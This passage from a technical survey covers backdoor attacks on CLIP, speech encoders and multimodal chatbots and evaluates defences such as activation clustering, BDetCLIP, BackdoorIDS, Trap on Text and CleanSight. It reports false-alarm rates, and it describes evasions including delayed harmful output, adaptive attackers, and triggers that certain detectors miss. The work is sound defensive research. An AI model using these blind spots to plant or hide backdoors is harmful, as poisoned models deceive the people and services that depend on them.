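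An attacker can respond by starting the harmful text later in the answer. With a seven-token delay, an attack that required both triggers still succeeded 43.3% of the time after filtering. Tracking 12 tokens instead of five reduced this to 3.3%. The standard version already takes about four seconds per example, roughly twice as long as TCAP. That is manageable for a few thousand fine-tuning examples, but processing the 2.3 million pairs in CC3M on the same hardware would take more than 100 days.

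### When gender is easier to find than the trigger

The separability assumption did not hold in its most direct test on a speech model. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) applied activation clustering to the WavLM encoder's vectors for four attacks, which targeted transcription, emotion, age and gender. The trigger was again a typewriter click, and the poisoning rate was 5% for transcription and 7.5% for the other tasks. The paper also reports that a reused SpeechLLM encoder passed on the emotion backdoor 63.5% of the time, well below the 99.85% reported in *Backdoor Attacks Against Speech Language Models*.

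For the emotion attack, the researchers took every training recording labelled "angry", both real angry speech and poisoned recordings. Transcription has no classes, so they used 10,000 clean recordings and 500 poisoned ones. For the age attack, which targeted age 25, they used speakers aged 18 to 32. They reduced each recording's vector to 20 dimensions and divided the recordings into two clusters.

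The clusters did not isolate the poisoned recordings in any of the four attacks. In the attacks on transcription, emotion and age, they mainly separated men from women. In the age attack, one cluster was 98% male, and 35% of its recordings were poisoned. Deleting that cluster would have removed a large amount of clean speech and nearly all the men.

The backdoor left a trace in the vectors. Fortier and colleagues ran recordings through the poisoned encoder with and without the click. The average cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.62 for the transcription attack and between 0.77 and 0.87 for the others. In a clean model, the click barely changed the vectors. However, a defender has only one version of each training recording and has to find the change among the other differences between speakers and sentences.

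A simple calculation shows why a common feature can hide a rarer one. Suppose a share $p$ of the recordings have some feature that shifts their vectors by a distance $d$. Splitting the data by that feature reduces the average squared distance to the cluster centres by

$$p(1-p)\,d^2$$

The clustering method looks for the split that most reduces the variance within clusters. This reduction is $p(1-p)$ times the squared distance between the two groups' average vectors, where $p$ is the share of recordings in one group. If half the speakers are women, $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for a split by gender. For a split that isolates 500 poisoned recordings among 10,500, it is about 0.045. The click would therefore have to shift the vectors about 2.3 times as far as gender does for the method to separate poisoned recordings from clean ones. A model trained to report a speaker's words, emotion, age and gender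 probably represents all of these strongly, whereas the trigger matters for only one task and a small share of the data.

When the recordings were split into four clusters, the poison ended up in a single cluster for every attack. The researchers found that number by trial and error, using their knowledge of which recordings were poisoned. A defender would not know when to stop adding clusters, or which one to delete. In the emotion attack, 84% of one cluster consisted of recordings of the sentence "It's eleven o'clock", spoken by 72 actors. A defender could easily find this cluster suspicious, although the sentence is an ordinary part of the dataset.

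Clustering men and women separately would remove the strongest feature, but the spoken sentence might then become the strongest. Looking at more specific parts of the representation may work better. When Liu and colleagues averaged over all the heads in each layer instead of selecting the most informative ones, TCAP's F1 score for the blended trigger fell from at least 95% to between 15% and 43%. Selecting individual dimensions of a speech encoder's vectors might similarly reveal a trigger that is hard to detect in the whole vector, but the speech study did not test this.

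## Detecting triggered inputs while a model is in use

A company that can't inspect a model's training data or repair its weights can still check each input as it arrives. It assumes that the model may be poisoned, doesn't know the trigger, and has to decide whether to trust the output for each picture or question. Trigger inversion produces one result for the whole model, whereas a run-time detector has to produce one for every input.

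An effective trigger determines the output almost by itself, so the model stops responding to things that should matter, such as the rest of the picture or the wording of the question. Most run-time detectors rely on this side effect. The defender can change one of those things and measure how much the output changes. If it barely changes, the input may contain a trigger.

### Changing the text that CLIP compares with a picture

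Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, keep the picture fixed and change the text. For each category, a language model writes several accurate descriptions, such as the colours and fins of a goldfish. It also writes an irrelevant sentence, for example about sunlight on a city street, which the researchers attach to the category's name. The detector then compares the picture with both kinds of text:

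$$\Omega(x) = \sum_{y} \big[\cos(u,\, v_y) - \cos(u,\, w_y)\big]$$

Here $u$ is the picture's vector, $v_y$ is the average vector of the accurate descriptions of category $y$, and $w_y$ is the vector of the text with the irrelevant sentence. The difference between the two kinds of text affects clean pictures more than triggered ones, so the detector flags a picture if $\Omega$ is below a threshold. Niu and colleagues suggest that most triggers are meaningless patterns, which detailed descriptions cannot match well.

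BDetCLIP was tested on 50,000 ImageNet pictures with a version of OpenAI's CLIP that had been poisoned by fine-tuning on 500,000 image-caption pairs, 1,500 of them with a trigger. The table gives AUC values for BDetCLIP and three older detectors that alter only the picture. STRIP lays other pictures over it, SCALE-UP amplifies its pixel values, and TeCo adds corruptions such as noise and fog.

| Attack | BDetCLIP | TeCo | SCALE-UP | STRIP |
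|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.740 | 0.597 |
| Second image blended in | 0.943 | 0.974 | 0.670 | 0.215 |
| ISSBA (invisible trigger) | 0.927 | 0.496 | 0.515 | 0.351 |
| Liang-BadCLIP | 0.694 | 0.443 | 0.669 | 0.794 |
| Liang-BadCLIP after CleanCLIP | 0.909 | 0.433 | 0.510 | 0.732 |

BDetCLIP did poorly on Liang-BadCLIP, perhaps because the attack's meaningful patch makes triggered pictures respond to descriptions much as ordinary ones do. Retraining with CleanCLIP raised BDetCLIP's AUC to 0.909, although CleanCLIP alone only slightly weakens this attack. Newer attacks may be even harder to defend against, since Liang and colleagues report that BadCLIP++ kept a success rate above 99.90% under nineteen defences of various kinds.

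The method processed the 50,000 pictures in just over three minutes, while TeCo took more than ten hours. Using GPT-4 to write the texts for 101 types of food cost $2.50, and the company only has to do this once. The defender needs vectors from both of CLIP's encoders but not the model's weights. Niu and colleagues do not report false-alarm rates. They also do not test the method against attackers who know about it, leaving that to future work.

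### Masking the picture piece by piece

Many image encoders have no matching text encoder. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only the image encoder. It divides the picture into 256 squares and masks them one after another in random order. The encoder produces a vector at each step, and the detector examines the first three quarters of these vectors.

The vector of a clean picture changes gradually, since each masked square removes a little information. The vector of a triggered picture hardly changes at first, because it depends mostly on the trigger. Once the masking has damaged the trigger enough to disable it, the encoder's output depends on the rest of the picture, and the vector changes abruptly.

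To find the jump, the detector takes the average cosine distance $\bar d$ between the first five vectors and sets a radius

$$r = s\,\bar d$$

where $s$ is 5 for small encoders and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA. A clustering algorithm then joins vectors that lie within this radius of each other. Suppose $s$ is 50 and a triggered picture starts with an average distance of 0.0002. The radius is then 0.01, and a jump of 0.3 splits the sequence into two clusters. One cluster counts as clean, and more than one raises an alarm.

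In each test, 5% of the pictures carried a trigger.

| Attack | Model | Triggered inputs caught | False alarms | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | ResNet-18 | 95.78% | 17.38% | 0.03 |
| Drupe | ResNet-34 | 82.75% | 19.18% | 0.03 |
| Liang-BadCLIP | CLIP ResNet-50 | 93.08% | 28.38% | 0.22 |
| Liang-BadCLIP | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 95.84% | 25.76% | 0.20 |
| BadVision | LLaVA-1.5 | 97.00% | 23.78% | 3.23 |

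The detector caught most triggered inputs, including those from BadVision, an attack that DECREE had missed when scanning the encoder itself. The lower detection rate for Drupe, an attack designed to make triggered vectors resemble clean ones, is partly misleading because the backdoor worked on only 49% of the pictures the detector missed, compared with 90% of those it caught.

The false alarms are a serious problem. If every flagged picture counts as an error, the accuracy of the ViT-B/32 model falls from 61.39% to 46.92%. Some clean pictures may raise an alarm because the first few masked squares cover only plain sky or a blank wall, which makes the starting distance, and therefore the radius, very small. Using 64 larger squares reduced false alarms on this model to 6.67%, but also reduced the share of triggered pictures caught to 86.4%. Huang and colleagues report no test against an attacker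 who knows how BackdoorIDS works.

### Replacing the question with nonsense

A chatbot's answer should depend on the question as well as the picture. In *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, Rong, Huang and colleagues use a method called Trap on Text to test whether it does. The method replaces every token of the question with a random one, leaves the picture unchanged, and runs the model again.

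Suppose a user asks how many cats are in a photo. A clean model might confidently answer "two", then give a different, less certain answer to a nonsense question about the same photo. If the photo contains a trigger, a backdoored model may reply "I can't answer this question" to both, with about the same confidence.

The detector first looks for a phrase that occurs in both answers. If it finds one, it compares the model's uncertainty in the two runs, using the average entropy of the next-token probabilities:

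$$H(a) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i p_{t,i}\log p_{t,i}$$

$T$ is the number of tokens in answer $a$, and $p_{t,i}$ is the probability of vocabulary entry $i$ at step $t$. The entropy is zero when the model assigns probability 1 to a single vocabulary entry at every step. The detector raises an alarm if the entropies of the two answers differ by less than a threshold.

Rong and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B on two question-answering datasets, with either a patch or a blended image as the trigger. When they poisoned 10% of the fine-tuning data, the attacks succeeded 91% to 100% of the time without the detector and at most 0.30% of the time with it. When they poisoned only 1% of the data, patch attacks on LLaVA still succeeded 4.77% of the time despite the detector. In four tests against attackers who had adapted to the detector, it reduced success rates from between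 22% and 99% to 4.54% or less.

Accuracy on clean questions barely changed, which suggests few false alarms, but Rong and colleagues give no false-alarm rate and do not explain whether a wrongly flagged question counts as an error. False alarms could be more common in other uses than on these datasets. A model that properly refuses to discuss a violent photograph might repeat its refusal whatever the question, and a captioning model might describe the picture in similar words each time.

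The paper also reports no running time, but the detector needs a second answer to every question, which could roughly double the computation. The detector works without the model's weights, but its confidence check requires token probabilities. A company that receives only finished text from a supplier can therefore run only the phrase check.

### Measuring attention to the question

A company that runs the model itself can look inside it for the same insensitivity. CleanSight, a defence by Zhang and colleagues, detects triggered inputs by checking for tokens that draw attention away from the user's text, and then tries to answer those inputs safely. It works on live inputs, whereas TCAP checks training data for a related shift in attention.

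For each attention head $h$ in three middle layers, CleanSight calculates

$$S_h = \frac{\text{attention to the image}}{\text{attention to the question}}, \qquad d = \sqrt{\sum_h \left(\frac{S_h - \mu_h}{\sigma_h}\right)^2}$$

The mean $\mu_h$ and standard deviation $\sigma_h$ come from 200 clean examples. If a head's ratio averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a ratio of 0.9 is four standard deviations above the mean and adds 16 to the sum. CleanSight flags an input if $d$ exceeds the 99th percentile of the clean examples. It then hides from the later layers the image tokens that receive unusually high attention, and the model answers using the remaining tokens.

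The main tests used six attacks on the connector of LLaVA-1.5-7B and four datasets. In all 24 combinations of attack and dataset, CleanSight cut the attack's success rate from at least 92% to at most 4.74%. Choosing the right tokens to hide was essential, because hiding 90% of the image tokens at random left three attacks working at least 98% of the time. In further tests by Zhang and colleagues on four sizes of Qwen3-VL, up to 32 billion parameters, the attacks never succeeded.

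Performance on clean inputs usually changed little, but with the VLOOD backdoor, the score on OKVQA, a set of questions that require outside knowledge, fell from 66.54% to 53.26%.

In tests with different poisoning rates, CleanSight caught 97% to 100% of triggered inputs and wrongly flagged 1% to 7% of clean ones. The attacks failed when only 0.1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. Backdoors trained to avoid CleanSight succeeded 53% to 100% of the time without the defence and at most 7.4% of the time with it. CleanSight still caught at least 92% of their triggered inputs.

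The defender needs access to the model's internal attention. Zhang and colleagues do not report how long detection takes, but it should add little time because the ratios come from calculations the model already performs.

### Setting a threshold with a stated error rate

CleanSight's threshold should in principle produce a false alarm rate of about 1%, but the measured rate was often higher. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to backdoors. This statistical method can guarantee a limit on the false alarm rate under one assumption.

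The defender collects $n$ clean reference inputs and gives each a suspicion score $\alpha_i$. A new input with score $\alpha_{\text{new}}$ gets the value

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of references with } \alpha_i \ge \alpha_{\text{new}}}{n+1}$$

and the detector flags it if $p \le \varepsilon$. With 199 references and $\varepsilon$ = 1%, it flags an input only if at most one reference looks equally or more suspicious.

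The limit on false alarms assumes exchangeability, which means that the new clean input and the $n$ references were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new input is then equally likely to have any rank among the $n+1$ scores, so the chance that it ranks high enough to raise a false alarm is at most $\varepsilon$. This limit holds for any scoring method, but it does not measure how many triggered inputs the detector will catch. The limit no longer applies if the references are holiday photos and users start to upload medical scans.

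Niu and colleagues' suggested threshold for BDetCLIP fits this scheme. It is the most suspicious score among $n$ clean pictures, which limits the false-alarm rate to $1/(n+1)$ if exchangeability holds. CleanSight breaks that assumption slightly because it uses the same 200 examples to compute $\mu_h$ and $\sigma_h$ and to set its threshold. Those examples will tend to look more typical than new ones, which may explain some of the extra false alarms. Using separate clean examples for the two steps would avoid this.

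Chen and colleagues' own detector, CASCADE, filters image-caption pairs before training, so it cannot be applied directly at run time, when images usually arrive without captions. It also reverses the guarantee by using the 100 pairs that look most poisoned as references, so that $\varepsilon$ limits the share of poisoned pairs it accepts as clean. The assumption behind the guarantee is harder to satisfy here because the references are the most extreme pairs, not a random sample of poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues call it an idealised condition and rely on experiments to show that the method tolerates moderate violations.

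In tests of nine attacks on CLIP, with 0.5% of the pairs poisoned, CASCADE's average AUC was 0.987. Catching every poisoned pair would have meant removing an average of 5.79% of the clean pairs. Against attackers who knew the method, the AUC fell to between 0.939 and 0.958, and catching every poisoned pair would have meant removing between 8.76% and 11.38% of the clean pairs.

### A million pictures and ten triggers

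Even a 1% false-alarm rate can overwhelm a service when triggers are very rare. Suppose a website receives a million pictures a day, ten of which carry a trigger. Its detector catches 97% of triggered pictures and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, the rates CleanSight achieved in one of its tests. If $\pi$ is the share of pictures with a trigger, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are genuine is

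$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.00001 \times 0.97}{0.00001 \times 0.97 + 0.99999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.1\%$$

The website would flag nine or ten triggered pictures a day, along with about 10,000 clean ones. At BackdoorIDS's rates for CLIP ViT-B/32, it would flag about 258,000 clean pictures a day.

Triggers are usually far more common in test sets. In the main BDetCLIP tests, 30% of the pictures contained a trigger. If a detector had the website's rates, 98% of its alarms would be correct at that share. Its AUC would be the same in both situations because AUC does not depend on how common triggers are.

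For half of the website's alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000. With $n$ clean references, the smallest possible $p$ in the conformal method is $1/(n+1)$, so guaranteeing that rate would take about 100,000 references, far more than the 200 examples CleanSight uses.

The harm from false alarms depends on what the system does with flagged inputs. If it flags 10,000 pictures a day and only ten contain triggers, carefully reviewing them all is impractical, and refusing them all would annoy many customers. A defence that still answers flagged inputs can tolerate more false alarms. When Zhang and colleagues masked high-attention tokens in every input, whether flagged or not, accuracy on one dataset was about ten percentage points lower than with their full method. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean inputs and masking reduced accuracy on those inputs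 by the same amount, average accuracy on clean inputs would fall by about 0.1 points.

### Which detector fits which interface

The choice of detector depends first on what the defender can read.

| What the defender can read | Detectors that can run |
|---|---|
| Image vectors only | BackdoorIDS |
| Image and text vectors from CLIP | BDetCLIP and BackdoorIDS |
| Text vectors only | None of the four |
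| Generated answers only | The phrase check from Trap on Text |
| Answers with token probabilities | Trap on Text |
| The full multimodal language model | CleanSight, Trap on Text, and BackdoorIDS on the image encoder |

A photo app that uses only CLIP's image vectors could still run BDetCLIP if its developer kept the matching text encoder. A search engine's operator should check pictures as they enter the index, not only those that users submit as queries. BackdoorIDS takes 0.2 seconds per picture, so it would need a little over two days to check a million pictures on one graphics card. However, at its default settings it would wrongly flag about a quarter of the clean ones.

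Even when a detector can be run, it may check for a symptom that the attack doesn't produce. Trap on Text would probably miss BadVision, because the chatbot's answers should still change with the question. CleanSight might miss it too, since Zhang and colleagues assume a clean image encoder. BackdoorIDS is the better choice against BadVision because it examines the image encoder, which carries the backdoor.

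All four methods were developed for triggers in pictures and largely don't cover typed triggers. BDetCLIP uses its own texts and never examines the user's query, so it cannot detect the nonsense string that activates BadTextTower. Trap on Text replaces the whole question, including any trigger word, so the answer would change as it does for a clean input and the detector would let the original question through.
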